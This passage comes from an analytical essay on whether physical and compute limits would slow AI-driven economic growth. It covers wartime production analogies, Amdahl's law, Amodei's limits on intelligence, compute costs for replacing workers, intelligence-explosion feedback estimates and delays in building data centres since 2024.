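| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small video-guided drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

They treat accelerations of 1.4 to 2.2 as the most comparable and apply them to robots. Quadruped production would then double every 5 to 8 months. Humanoid production would reach 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030, well above the estimate from factories and reducers. The lower estimate deserves more weight because it accounts for the specific shortages robot makers would face.

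The wartime cases show that an industrial country can multiply its output of complicated machines every year for several years. They also show that urgency has limits, since the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, even with huge sums from the government.

But wartime governments could order car factories to make military vehicles, whereas a robot maker would have to outbid carmakers for workers and parts. On the other hand, robots that could replace much manual labour might attract far more investment than any of these products did. The comparisons also provide little evidence about products that are already growing fast. Before the shock, American tank production was already more than doubling each year while shell production was flat, and it is far from clear that the same multiplier should apply to humanoids.

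### When one step has to follow another

Extra factories are no help to a project that is waiting for a test result. Amdahl's law describes this problem. The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that additional processors speed up only the part of a calculation that they can share. For a project whose steps happen one after another, if AI does a fraction f of the work s times faster, the whole project becomes

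S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. Suppose thinking takes up 30% of a ten-year project. If AI makes the thinking instantaneous, the project still takes seven years, so S is only 1.43. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in hardware design, gives the example of a stage that takes 20% of the time. Doing it 20 times faster makes the project 1.235 times faster, and no further improvement in that stage can raise this above 1.25. The paper adds that real projects are not strictly sequential and that AI may speed up other stages too, such as checking the design.

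Amdahl's law also applies to one project at a time. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) contrasts it with Gustafson's law, which is based on the observation that people with more processors often take on more work instead of finishing the same work sooner. If thinking were no longer a constraint, a research institute could run ten projects at once and, after the first seven years, get results ten times as often. It would also need ten times as many laboratories, test machines or patients.

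Drug development shows how much time can remain after AI speeds up some steps. A new drug often takes more than ten years and a billion dollars to reach the market, according to *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (2026). Hebenstreit and colleagues report that one company used AI to find a drug candidate for pulmonary fibrosis in 18 months instead of at least five or six years. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) cites an industry estimate that the next stage, up to the first trial in people, could shrink from about 24 months to between 12 and 15.

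If trials and approval then take another seven years, the whole process would shrink from about 14.5 years to 9.6. That is only 1.5 times faster, even though the first stage would be more than three times faster. Even if AI finished both early stages instantly, patients would still wait seven years. These savings are industry figures and may be optimistic.

### Amodei's limits on intelligence

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes such limits more broadly in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He starts from complementary inputs, such as pilots and planes. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. He argues that we should likewise ask how much extra intelligence helps with a given task and what else the task requires.

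The first limit on his list is the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at their own pace and many experiments build on earlier ones. Another is a lack of data. Particle physicists, for example, have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and more intelligence might not help much until someone built a bigger accelerator. Some systems are also so chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than is possible now. The last two limits are human constraints, such as trial regulations and people's reluctance to change their habits, and the laws of physics.

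Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time. It might develop cell experiments that replace slower ones on animals. He predicts that powerful AI could achieve the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. But he is very sceptical that it could do 100 years' worth in one year, because running experiments and developing equipment take time, and researchers have to repeat both a certain number of times to learn what they can't deduce.

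Amodei's case for a tenfold speed-up rests on a few major discoveries, perhaps one a year, which he thinks account for more than half of the progress in biology. Many could have come sooner. Scientists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei also thinks that most such discoveries don't depend on each other, so researchers could pursue many at once. He has worked in biology, but he also runs a company that sells AI, and he calls his figures guesses.

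Hebenstreit and colleagues reviewed studies of AI in research and concluded that current systems could make biomedical work about twice as fast. They put the potential of future systems at up to 100 times for cognitive tasks and 25 times for physical ones. These figures can be combined with a more general form of Amdahl's law. Suppose a project consists of 45% thinking, 45% laboratory work and 10% waiting for cells to grow, which nothing can speed up. The project becomes

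1 / (0.45/100 + 0.45/25 + 0.10) ≈ 8

times faster, which is close to Amodei's tenfold. If waiting makes up 30% of the project and the rest is again split equally, the speed-up is only about 3. The result therefore depends mostly on how much of the waiting is truly unavoidable, and the review doesn't measure that. The eight senior biomedical researchers whom the team consulted doubted that AI would greatly speed up the design and execution of experiments, although they found large gains in writing and publishing papers plausible.

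Amodei has a good answer to part of the problem with drug trials. He says much of the delay arises because most new drugs barely work, so only a large trial can detect the benefit. A standard rule of thumb gives the number of patients needed in each of two groups as

n ≈ 16/d²,

where d is the drug's effect divided by the normal variation between patients. A weak drug with a d of 0.2 needs about 400 patients per group, while a strong one with a d of 0.8 needs only 25. Better drugs could therefore go through much smaller trials. He notes that regulators approved mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months and thinks they could arguably have done it in about two.

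A small trial enrolls its patients faster but doesn't necessarily finish sooner. Measuring five-year survival requires following patients for five years, however few there are. The COVID trials could be quick partly because the virus was so common that differences between the groups soon appeared.

### How to shorten the sequence

Some readers thought Amodei conceded too much to bottlenecks. One commenter in the online discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* doubted that anyone could be confident that most of the bottlenecks he described were impossible to speed up or avoid.

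Running more tests at once can shorten a sequence of tests. Suppose engineers want to find the highest of 1,000 temperature settings that a new alloy can survive for a year. If they test one sample at a time and halve the range after each result, they need ten rounds and therefore ten years. With nine samples at once, each round cuts the range to a tenth, so they need only three years and 27 samples. With 999 samples at once, they can finish in one year, but they use about a hundred times as many samples as when testing one at a time. Adding more samples can't reduce the time further, because each test takes a year.

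Hebenstreit and colleagues describe an automated chemistry system that carried out 688 experiments in eight days, running 16 at a time. That was roughly 40 times faster than doing them manually at half a day each. If the batches ran back to back around the clock, each took about four and a half hours. Most of the gain therefore came from running many experiments at once and working through the night. This helps much less if every experiment depends on the one before.

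Better choices of what to test can also save rounds. If a computer model could narrow the alloy's limit to ten of the 1,000 settings, testing nine samples would find the answer within a year. *Revolutionizing Clinical Trials* (2025) proposes using AI to stop failing drug trials earlier and to design late-stage trials that confirm a drug's benefit and help refine its use. Regulators usually require two large confirmatory trials before they approve a drug. Stopping a bad drug early frees patients and money for better ones, but doesn't shorten a good drug's trials.

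Simulation might remove some physical tests, but Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts that it can do so for most skills. He argues that an AI confined to a data centre would struggle to tell whether it was really getting better at a task without trying it in the real world. In one software benchmark he cites, the programs' maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted. Some information doesn't exist until people respond to a product, so no simulator could contain it.

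Reed's argument concerns the skills of AI systems and is strongest for tasks that depend on human preferences, such as negotiating or running a company. It is weaker for materials such as alloys, whose behaviour engineers can often simulate from known physics. But they still have to check the simulation. Even the machine-learning method for predicting battery lifetimes needed real test data from about half of the prototypes.

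All of these methods work better with more equipment. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar suggest that some technologies might not advance faster until an industrial explosion has begun, because researchers lack the physical infrastructure for their experiments. In that case, rapid growth with existing technology would come first and pay for the laboratories.

Drugs against ageing are perhaps the hardest case, because their full effects take decades to appear. Amodei hopes for reliable biomarkers, such as a blood test that shows within months whether a drug has slowed ageing. Researchers could look for one in blood samples collected in studies decades ago, since they already know how long many of the donors lived. But those donors never took the new drug, so researchers would still have to follow people who did to be sure that a drug that improves the test result also lengthens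 life.

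## Compute: how much AI work can be done at once

Choosing better experiments, simulating alloys and screening drugs all take AI labour, which itself uses physical resources. A trained model is a file of numbers that costs almost nothing to copy, so the file is non-rival, like a battery design. But a running copy is rival, because the chips it occupies can't run another copy at the same time.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the number of copies that can run at once as

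A × K_inf / c,

where K_inf is the computing capacity available for running models, c is the capacity that one copy needs at the start, and A is how much more efficient the software has become since then. If a company has 50,000 chips and each copy needs half a chip, it can run 100,000 copies. Saving the file another million times wouldn't let it run one more, but software that was twice as efficient would let it run 200,000.

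### Three uses of one stock

AI companies use their chips in three ways. Training produces a new model. Experiments test ideas for better models, usually in trial runs smaller than the final one. Inference runs a finished model, either for customers or for the company's own researchers. The same chips can often do all three jobs, so

training + experiments + inference ≤ total compute.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Inference has grown quickly since. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI models for internal coding had risen a hundredfold in six months, so it must have started below 1%.

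A laboratory with 100,000 chips might use 10,000 to train its next model, 60,000 to run experiments and 30,000 to run AI researchers. To double the number of AI researchers, it would need another 30,000 chips. If it took them all from experiments, it would have twice as many researchers but could run only half as many experiments. The laboratory can avoid this choice only by getting more chips or more efficient software.

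### The bill for replacing 100 million workers

*The AI Industrial Explosion* gives figures for roughly estimating how much compute it would take to replace human workers. Binder starts from a 2020 estimate by Joseph Carlsmith that one petaflop per second (PFLOP/s), or a quadrillion calculations a second, is plausibly enough to match a human brain. People work only about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so AI that works around the clock would need about 0.23 PFLOP/s for each worker it replaces.

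A server with eight chips delivers about 30 PFLOP/s, enough to replace about 130 workers. It costs around $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power equipment. Replacing 100 million workers would take about 770,000 servers and cost about $330 billion.

Carlsmith's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude, and the bill changes in proportion:

| Compute per worker | Units for 100 million workers | Total cost | Cost per worker |
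|---|---|---|---|
| A hundredth of the central figure | 7,700 | $3.3 billion | $33 |
| Central figure | 770,000 | $330 billion | $3,300 |
| 10 times the central figure | 7.7 million | $3.3 trillion | $33,000 |
| 100 times the central figure | 77 million | $33 trillion | $330,000 |

At the central estimate, compute would hardly limit the replacement of labour. The hardware to replace one worker costs less than three weeks' pay at $30 an hour, and the total cost is about 1% of a year's US GDP.

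At a hundred times the central figure, the total cost would be more than a year of US GDP. The hardware for one worker would take five and a half years to pay for itself at the same wage, and by then the chips might be obsolete. Firms would use AI to replace their best-paid staff and leave most other jobs to people. The servers would also draw over 900 gigawatts at the 12 kilowatts each that Binder assumes, roughly twice average US electricity use.

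The high figures are plausible. In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) quotes a range of 10 to 1,000 PFLOP/s for a human brain. Chips also rarely run at their full rated speed. At 30% of that speed, even the central cost estimate would be $1.1 trillion. But software that does one job well may need far less computing power than a brain, as a pocket calculator does.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* puts the world's AI computing capacity in 2025 at about 10,000,000 PFLOP/s. The number of workers AI could replace as soon as it was capable of their work depends on the compute needed per worker, which is uncertain. The 2025 capacity is enough to replace 43 million workers at the central estimate, but only 430,000 if each requires a hundred times as much compute.

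The amount of compute each worker needs matters less in later years if the supply of chips keeps multiplying. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that world AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. At that pace, a hundredfold increase takes just under four years, whereas at 20% a year it would take 25. The scarcity argument therefore depends less on compute per worker than on how long the chip supply can keep growing at close to its present rate.

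### An economy that runs on compute

Restrepo works out what happens when compute is the scarce resource. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a recipe for turning compute into any kind of useful work. The amount of a given task that gets done is

X = L + Q/α,

where L is the human labour on the task, Q is the compute on it, and α is the compute needed to match one unit of labour.

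The model separates bottleneck work from supplementary work. Bottleneck work has to keep expanding for the economy to keep growing, since otherwise its price would rise without limit. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, delivering goods and doing science. The economy can grow without expanding supplementary work, which Restrepo called accessory work in an earlier draft. Live performance and hospitality may be supplementary.

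A small example shows how the model works. Each unit of output needs one unit of design and one of inspection, and 100 designers and 100 inspectors make 100 units a year. Matching a designer takes 1 unit of compute and matching an inspector takes 3. AI might seem best suited to design, where it is cheap, with people left to inspect. But then output could never exceed what the inspectors could check. Firms therefore put compute into both tasks, and every extra unit of output takes 4 units of compute:

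Y = 100 + Q/4.

With 400 units of compute, output is 200. With 400,000 units, output is 100,100, and people account for about 0.1% of it. From then on, output grows at almost the same rate as compute.

AI can also do research, which raises output per unit of compute. In the long run output then grows at

g_Q × (1 + 1/β),

where g_Q is the growth rate of compute and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If compute grows by 20% a year and β is 2, output grows by 30%. Growth doesn't accelerate without limit in this model unless the growth of compute does.

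Research and production compete for the same chips, and Restrepo calculates the best long-run share for research as

g_Q / (βρ + (1 + β) × γ × g_Q),

where ρ is how much people discount the future and γ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With ρ at 3% and γ at 1, and the other values as before, research should get about 30% of all compute. It should get more at first if science has fallen behind what the available compute could achieve.

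Scarce compute also makes the change more gradual. When compute is plentiful, firms automate each task as soon as the software is good enough, and some wages fall suddenly. When it is scarce, firms first automate the tasks that need the least compute and leave the rest until they can afford more chips. This supports the weak conclusion that deployment will be slower than invention.

The model takes the growth of compute as given, so it can't settle the strong conclusion that economic growth will stay near its historical rate. It also leaves out copper and factories. For physical work, Restrepo treats Q as a bundle of compute and energy. If Q meant only chips, their recent growth would imply an economy that more than tripled every year, a rate close to Binder's upper limit for factories running around the clock.

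*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* adds physical tasks that machines may never be able to do. Output is then

Y = (Q/α)^(1 − b) × (productivity × labour)^b,

where b is the weight of physical work. If b is a half, compute grows by 20% a year, worker productivity grows by 1% and the workforce is constant, then output grows by 10.5%. Human work slows growth considerably here but can't stop it, because the formula sets σ, the ease of substitution, at 1. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, unlimited compute could only double output unless the physical work also expanded. The paper's sample timeline, in which physical work stays human for 92 years, is much less useful. It assumes that compute grows by only 22% a year and confuses calculations per second with calculations per year.

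### Does compute limit AI research?

If AI can improve its own software, the same chips will do more work each year. In the most extreme case, often called a software intelligence explosion, progress keeps accelerating with no new chips. One obstacle is that new ideas need testing, which uses compute.

Whitfill and Wu ask whether more researchers, human or artificial, can make up for a shortage of experiments. Perhaps they can, by designing each test more carefully or learning more from small ones. Or perhaps a large idea eventually needs a large test, and additional researchers would just wait for chips. In their model, progress in algorithms is

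dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(research compute, research labour)^λ.

Here θ is a constant. Ideas get easier to find if φ is above 1 and harder if it is below 1. λ is at most 1 and accounts for effort wasted when many people work at once. When compute and labour are substitutes (σ above 1), progress can explode on fixed compute if φ + λ is above 1, which earlier research suggests is possible. When they are complements, such an explosion requires φ to be above 1. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because progress would then explode even with a fixed number of human researchers.

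The estimate of σ is based on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as computing got much cheaper relative to salaries. The data cover 2014 to 2024 but include only 27 yearly observations across the four companies.

Their first specification measures research compute directly and gives a σ of 2.58, so researchers and compute are easy substitutes. The second counts how many experiments near the size of the latest models a company can afford:

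number of experiments ∝ research compute / training compute of the latest model.

This gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

The two specifications give conflicting results because each calculation got cheaper, while the latest models grew so much larger that the price of one full-size experiment rose faster than wages.

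Neither result is secure. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute for most firms and years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. The other estimate for OpenAI that year puts it at nine times training compute. Assuming a constant ratio also fixes the number of full-size experiments in advance, and they admit that the second result could be badly wrong because of this. If the first specification were correct, allowing for the size of the latest models shouldn't have changed the answer, but it changed it completely.

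The most important factor may be how well small experiments predict large ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size were just as informative, a company could run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-size test. Researchers already rely on small tests, and a constant advantage from doing so leaves σ unchanged. But if AI kept getting better at predicting large results from small tests, the compute limit would gradually loosen.

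### How strong the feedback loop is

Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call those findings inconclusive and measure the feedback loop as a whole instead. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models do more research, and the research improves the algorithms. With no additional compute or people, progress accelerates if

(return to research) × (extra research per unit of capability) × (extra capability from better algorithms) > 1.

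Capability here means a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. Algorithms and research inputs have each grown about threefold a year, which puts the first term at 1. The third term is about 6.5. The second term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so a model that scores one point higher must raise research effort by more than about 15%.

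Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9% per point. They take the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported from the latest Claude models and spread it evenly over the roughly 16 points that Claude models gained between early 2025 and mid-2026. They consider fourfold very likely an overestimate.

However, the average could hide a recent acceleration. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each point would have been worth about 17%, above the 15% threshold. But the threshold may be higher too. If the surge in AI coding now makes research inputs grow fourfold a year, the same threefold gain in algorithms implies a lower return to research, which raises the threshold to about 19%. The calculation is evidence against self-sustaining acceleration so far, but weak evidence about next year.

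The loop can also weaken over time. Shortages of experimental compute, human judgement or data would reduce what each more capable model adds. AI may also improve only some parts of model development. If two necessary steps each use half the compute and AI reduces one step's compute to zero, overall efficiency doubles and then stops improving. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI might get much better at optimising software without getting much better at most paid work, so research could accelerate while the economy barely changed.

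### More work from the same chips

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work each chip gets done on those tasks. If a laboratory's chips can do the work of 1,000 researchers, split evenly across 100 tasks, each task gets the work of ten researchers. When AI learns another 100 tasks, each task gets the work of only five, because the laboratory has no more AI labour than before. But efficiency alone isn't enough either, because the tasks that only people can do would limit overall research progress.

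Self-sustaining acceleration on fixed compute therefore needs both kinds of progress to outrun the growing difficulty of research. For efficiency the condition is

growth of efficiency / growth of research inputs > 1.

Tadepalli's central estimate for efficiency is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, which barely meets the condition. His estimate for capability is 3.45. When he varies all the inputs across their plausible ranges, both conditions hold in 49% of cases, though he warns against reading this as a probability. Efficiency is the tighter limit in 80% of cases. His model counts only the compute used to run AI researchers, so a shortage of compute for experiments or training could still prevent an acceleration even when both conditions hold.

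The rate at which efficiency improves accounts for more of the uncertainty than all his other inputs combined. Tadepalli and Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that differ widely:

| What researchers measured | Yearly efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| Running a model that reaches a fixed score on graduate science questions | 3.2-fold |
| Training a language model to a fixed standard, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold |
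| Training an image classifier to a fixed standard | 2.5-fold |
| Training a language model, counting only gains that don't depend on scale | 1.1-fold |
| All stages of model development | 3.5-fold to 10-fold |

The first row matters most for AI labour, although its estimate of 3.2-fold a year has a 90% confidence interval of 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold. At 3.2-fold a year, a fixed stock of chips could do a hundred times as much work of the same quality after four years. If the number of chips also kept doubling every seven months, the same increase would take about two years. A hundredfold increase would be enough to make the most demanding row of the table for 100 million workers equivalent to the central one.

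Efficiency gains increase how much AI work can be done, even if demand grows with them. When AI work gets cheaper, customers want more of it, and companies use the savings to run larger models, which may keep chips scarce and expensive. But a firm that needed 300 chips last year to handle its invoices needs about 100 this year, and anything it does with the other 200 is additional output.

The reply is stronger for AI research. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms help the final training run and the experiments in equal proportion. If a new method doubles the efficiency of both, the company can build a better model, but a full-size experiment for that model still uses the same share of the company's chips. Software progress alone therefore doesn't increase the number of experiments a company can run at the frontier.

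Efficiency gains may also depend on having more chips. In the study behind the fourth row, algorithms became 6,930 times more efficient over 11 years, but a factor of about 2,700 came from changes that help more as models get larger, and only a factor of 2.6 was independent of scale. If the number of chips stopped growing, much of this progress might stop too. Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead that researchers looked for methods suited to large models because they expected to have more chips every year. With a fixed stock, they would have looked for different methods, and nobody knows what they would have found.

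### Longer waits for more chips

The supply of chips could slow down well before it stops growing. In an essay on lead times, Epoch AI argues that each increase in scale takes longer to arrange than the last:

| Company's compute investment | What it has to do | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
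| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre or power station | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

On this view, investors won't risk a thousandfold expansion at once, because nobody knows what it would earn. They prefer to expand about tenfold, see how the products sell, and then decide what to do next. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase adds about a year to the lead time. At the time of the essay, OpenAI probably had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion worth around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

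The extra year is a rough guess. The essay's closing caveats use eight months instead and allow that it could be four. The AI company xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years is more typical. Investors may commit to the next expansion before the last one has paid off, especially if they fear a competitor will. A company can also hide a slowdown for a while by moving chips from other uses to training. Epoch AI thinks this could keep training runs growing fivefold a year for another year or two.

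The slowdown isn't visible in the 2026 figure for world capacity, also from Epoch AI, which has capacity doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year. If a dollar buys 40% more computing each year, spending that grows 2.2-fold buys about 3.1 times as much, so the two figures are consistent with steady growth. The comparison is loose because the forecast covers the value of one company's chips, while the 2026 figure covers the computing power of all companies' chips. Most of the delay that Epoch AI predicts would come later, once companies needed new chip factories.

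Even in the delayed forecast, growth from $15 billion to $1 trillion in ten years averages 52% a year, before counting any improvement in chips or software. If lead times were the only obstacle, they would delay the expansion of AI labour by several years, but it would still grow far faster than the economy has historically.

Paying for the chips could become a more lasting limit. A $1 trillion stock of chips is worth a little under 1% of annual world output. If the stock kept growing by 52% a year, it would reach $33 trillion in just over eight years, and chips wear out or become obsolete quickly. A world economy growing by 3% a year couldn't finance that for long, so by then AI would have to be raising output much faster than that for the expansion to continue.

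## Data-centre construction since 2024 as a test

A chip can't run an AI model until it has a building, cooling and electricity. Since 2024, the largest technology companies have had the money to buy nearly all of these that suppliers could sell them. Their building boom is a useful test of the scarcity argument because it shows what happens when buyers can pay but suppliers can't keep up.

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft plan to invest $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The total is approximate because Microsoft's $170 billion seems to cover the year to June 2027. The four companies had spent over $515 billion by the end of September. They spent over $210 billion of that in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. The planned investment equals about 2.4% of American GDP, though some of the money goes abroad.

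Spending is a poor measure of how much computing capacity the companies have added. About 65% of Alphabet's infrastructure investment in the third quarter went to servers and networking equipment, which can't be used until a building is ready. Prices have also risen, so spending can grow faster than capacity.

Electrical capacity is a better measure. Nearly 6 gigawatts (GW) of data centres came online in 2025, a record, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). One GW is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

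### How much of the plan was late

In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate (2026) predicted that 30 to 50% of the large data-centre capacity due in 2026 would not open that year. Wang (2026) gives the figures behind the prediction in *Data center outlook*. Developers planned to open at least 16 GW in 2026, across roughly 140 projects, but only about 5 GW was under construction. The other 11 GW showed no visible progress, and a large data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. In 2025, 26% of the expected capacity was delayed.

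Some journalists changed the prediction when reporting it. The original concerns delays worldwide, but Sims, in *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays*, applies it to the United States alone and adds cancellations. The 12 GW figure in other accounts covers only the United States.

Even if the predicted delays occur, 2026 would be a record year. About 11 GW would open if 30% of the 16 GW is late, and 8 GW if half is late, which is still a third more than in 2025. But the prediction assumes that several gigawatts with no visible progress in February would open within ten months. If only the 5 GW under construction opened, 2026 would fall short of 2025.

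Analysts at SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells a competing data set, think the prediction is badly wrong. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026) report that satellite images show two companies alone building more than 5 GW. Their forecast of how much capacity the largest companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% over six months. They argue that most of the "late" capacity comes from announced projects that nobody should have expected to open in 2026. Their full data are not public, so outsiders can't check the count.

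The property firm CBRE found 5.99 GW under construction in the United States at the end of 2025, according to Business Report's *Is America's data center boom slowing down?*. Some of that capacity would open after 2026, but the amount still suggests that a worldwide figure of 5 GW is too low. However, Martucci (2026) reports in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* that in September Goldman Sachs expected only 50 to 60% of planned capacity to come online.

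Company accounts offer more direct evidence of delay. Microsoft rents some of its computing capacity from smaller firms, and part of what it expected between July and September 2026 didn't arrive. It spent $45.2 billion that quarter, about 10% less than the $50 billion it had forecast, according to *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫*, a report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Microsoft now expects the missing capacity in the first half of 2027 and has cut its spending forecast for the year by only 3%.

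### From a site to a working data centre

At a data centre that the developer DataOne is building in New Jersey for the cloud company Nebius, the walls and roof of the first building went up very quickly, but fitting the cooling and electrical equipment took much longer. In March 2025 DataOne planned to finish the building, which has a capacity of 50 megawatts (MW), in four months. Late deliveries from a few suppliers added two months. The first 25 MW opened around October. In mid-December workers were still installing the chillers for the other half, and Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that they finished in January or February 2026. The building took 10 or 11 months, which is still very quick for the industry.

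It can take more than four years to get from buying land to opening a data centre, and construction is often the shorter part of that wait. The table shows some of the longest waits. The transformer and switchgear figures come from a vendor's blog post, Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020*, and are less certain than the rest, which come from SemiAnalysis.

| What the project needs | Wait | How firms respond |
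|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | 7–10 years in several metropolitan areas | Generate power on site, or buy land that already has a connection |
| Power transformer | 2.5–2.8 years | Order before construction starts, or buy from China |
| Tap-changer bushing (a part inside large transformers) | 3–5 years | Pay early for a place in the queue |
| Switchgear (switches and circuit breakers) | 10–18 months | Order early, or buy prefabricated units |
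| Gas turbine | Several years | Use fuel cells instead |

Equipment makers are expanding, but a new production line can take two to three years. Hitachi Energy announced a plant in South Boston, Virginia, in September 2025 and doesn't expect to open it until 2028. GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric have enough orders for their main products to last three or four years. Buyers of on-site power systems now commonly pay 10 to 15% in advance to hold a place in the queue, which favours companies with plenty of cash.

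Memory chips are also scarce, but the largest companies mostly deal with this by outbidding other buyers, which raises the cost of a data centre and leaves fewer chips for everybody else. Sims reports that data centres have taken up so much memory and storage production that computers and game consoles have become more expensive. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, named higher memory and storage costs as one reason spending would rise in the first half of 2027.

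Builders are also short of skilled workers. Introl puts the shortage in American construction at 439,000 people. In Abilene, Texas, developers pay inflated wages and house workers on site. Some now order prefabricated sections, as Chinese builders have for years, because these need fewer electricians and fitters at the site.

### Why a cheap part can stop an expensive building

Batteries, transformers and circuit breakers each account for less than a tenth of construction costs, according to Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site that draws on press reports. Their small share of the cost is a poor measure of their importance, because a data centre without a transformer can't use any of its chips. In the short run, the elasticity of substitution between transformers and everything else in the building is close to zero.

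Binder puts each server, with its share of the building, at $425,000 and 12 kilowatts, which implies that a 100 MW data centre costs about $3.5 billion. At an interest rate of 8%, leaving it idle costs about $23 million a month. If it is idle for lack of a transformer that normally costs $10 million, the owner would gain by paying up to three times that price to get the transformer a month sooner.

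Every data-centre owner would pay more to get transformers sooner, but higher bids can't increase the supply until new factories open. Transformers are a rival input, so a buyer who moves up the queue delays someone else. Much of the extra money becomes profit for the suppliers. Vertiv and Schneider Electric, which make electrical equipment for data centres, now have profit margins above 20%.

The real loss is often smaller than $23 million a month, because a company can delay its chip order or, if it has space, install the chips elsewhere. A Bloomberg columnist quoted in The Week's *Data centers* warns that AI companies could end up with more chips than their data centres can run.

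Over a few years, substitution gets easier. A developer who can't get a grid connection can build a power plant, and one who can't get turbines can try fuel cells. But each alternative has its own queue and often needs its own permits.

### The New Mexico pipeline

Oracle's Project Jupiter in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, shows how a physical shortage and a dispute over permits can delay the same project. Construction was originally due to start in late 2025, and the data centre was due to open in late 2026. It would run on two gas-fired power plants of its own instead of waiting for a grid connection.

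The project applied for air-pollution permits in November 2025. It requested a limit for each plant of just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for stricter rules. State officials calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In March 2026, after receiving about 7,155 public comments, they ordered a hearing and postponed their decision from April to July.

Turbines were also scarce. The application for one plant listed 34 of them but left the models open because the choice depended on what the developer could buy. In April Oracle dropped the turbines and applied to use fuel cells instead, which avoided the turbine shortage and would cut most of the pollution, leaving emissions of about 37 tons a year.

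But fuel cells need gas too, and the site had no pipeline. The pipeline company Transwestern had agreed to deliver gas by 15 August 2026. In March the state refused to let the pipeline cross its land. The federal energy regulator's staff then objected that the project lacked approval from the state's historic preservation office, and in May the regulator began a full review. Transwestern said there was no workable alternative route.

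In June Oracle still told investors that customers would get capacity in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expected no power before 2029. The Week reports that Oracle later issued a force majeure notice, which a company uses to protect itself when events beyond its control keep it from meeting a contract.

The delay from late 2026 to 2029 is weak evidence of a physical shortage. Scarce turbines and the lack of a quick grid connection pushed Oracle towards a new pipeline, but the pipeline was late because officials hadn't approved it.

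### The queue in Texas

In April 2026, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, was assessing requests from large users to connect more than 410 GW of new demand, nearly five times the grid's record demand of about 85 GW. Data centres accounted for over 87% of the requested capacity.

Most of these data centres will probably never be built. Developers could request a connection without having the money, the customers or sometimes even the land. Knuhtsen and colleagues classify 311 GW of the data-centre requests as phantom demand. A state law, Senate Bill 6, now requires applicants to show that they control a site, to pay at least $100,000 for a study and to accept that the grid may cut their supply. Speculative requests have begun to slow.

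The queue therefore greatly exaggerates the shortage. But even after subtracting the 311 GW, about 46 GW of data-centre requests remain, which is more than half of the state's record demand and more than any grid could add in a year or two.

### Opposition and doubtful financing

Local opposition delays projects elsewhere too. Google stopped work on two data centres in Finland after residents' objections led to an environmental review, and permit delays have put a Microsoft project in Michigan in doubt. Yet the most dramatic political measures often affect little construction. By April 2026 legislators in at least 12 American states had introduced bills to suspend data-centre building. Maine's bill would have imposed the first statewide ban, but the governor vetoed it, and developers had planned less than 5 MW there anyway.

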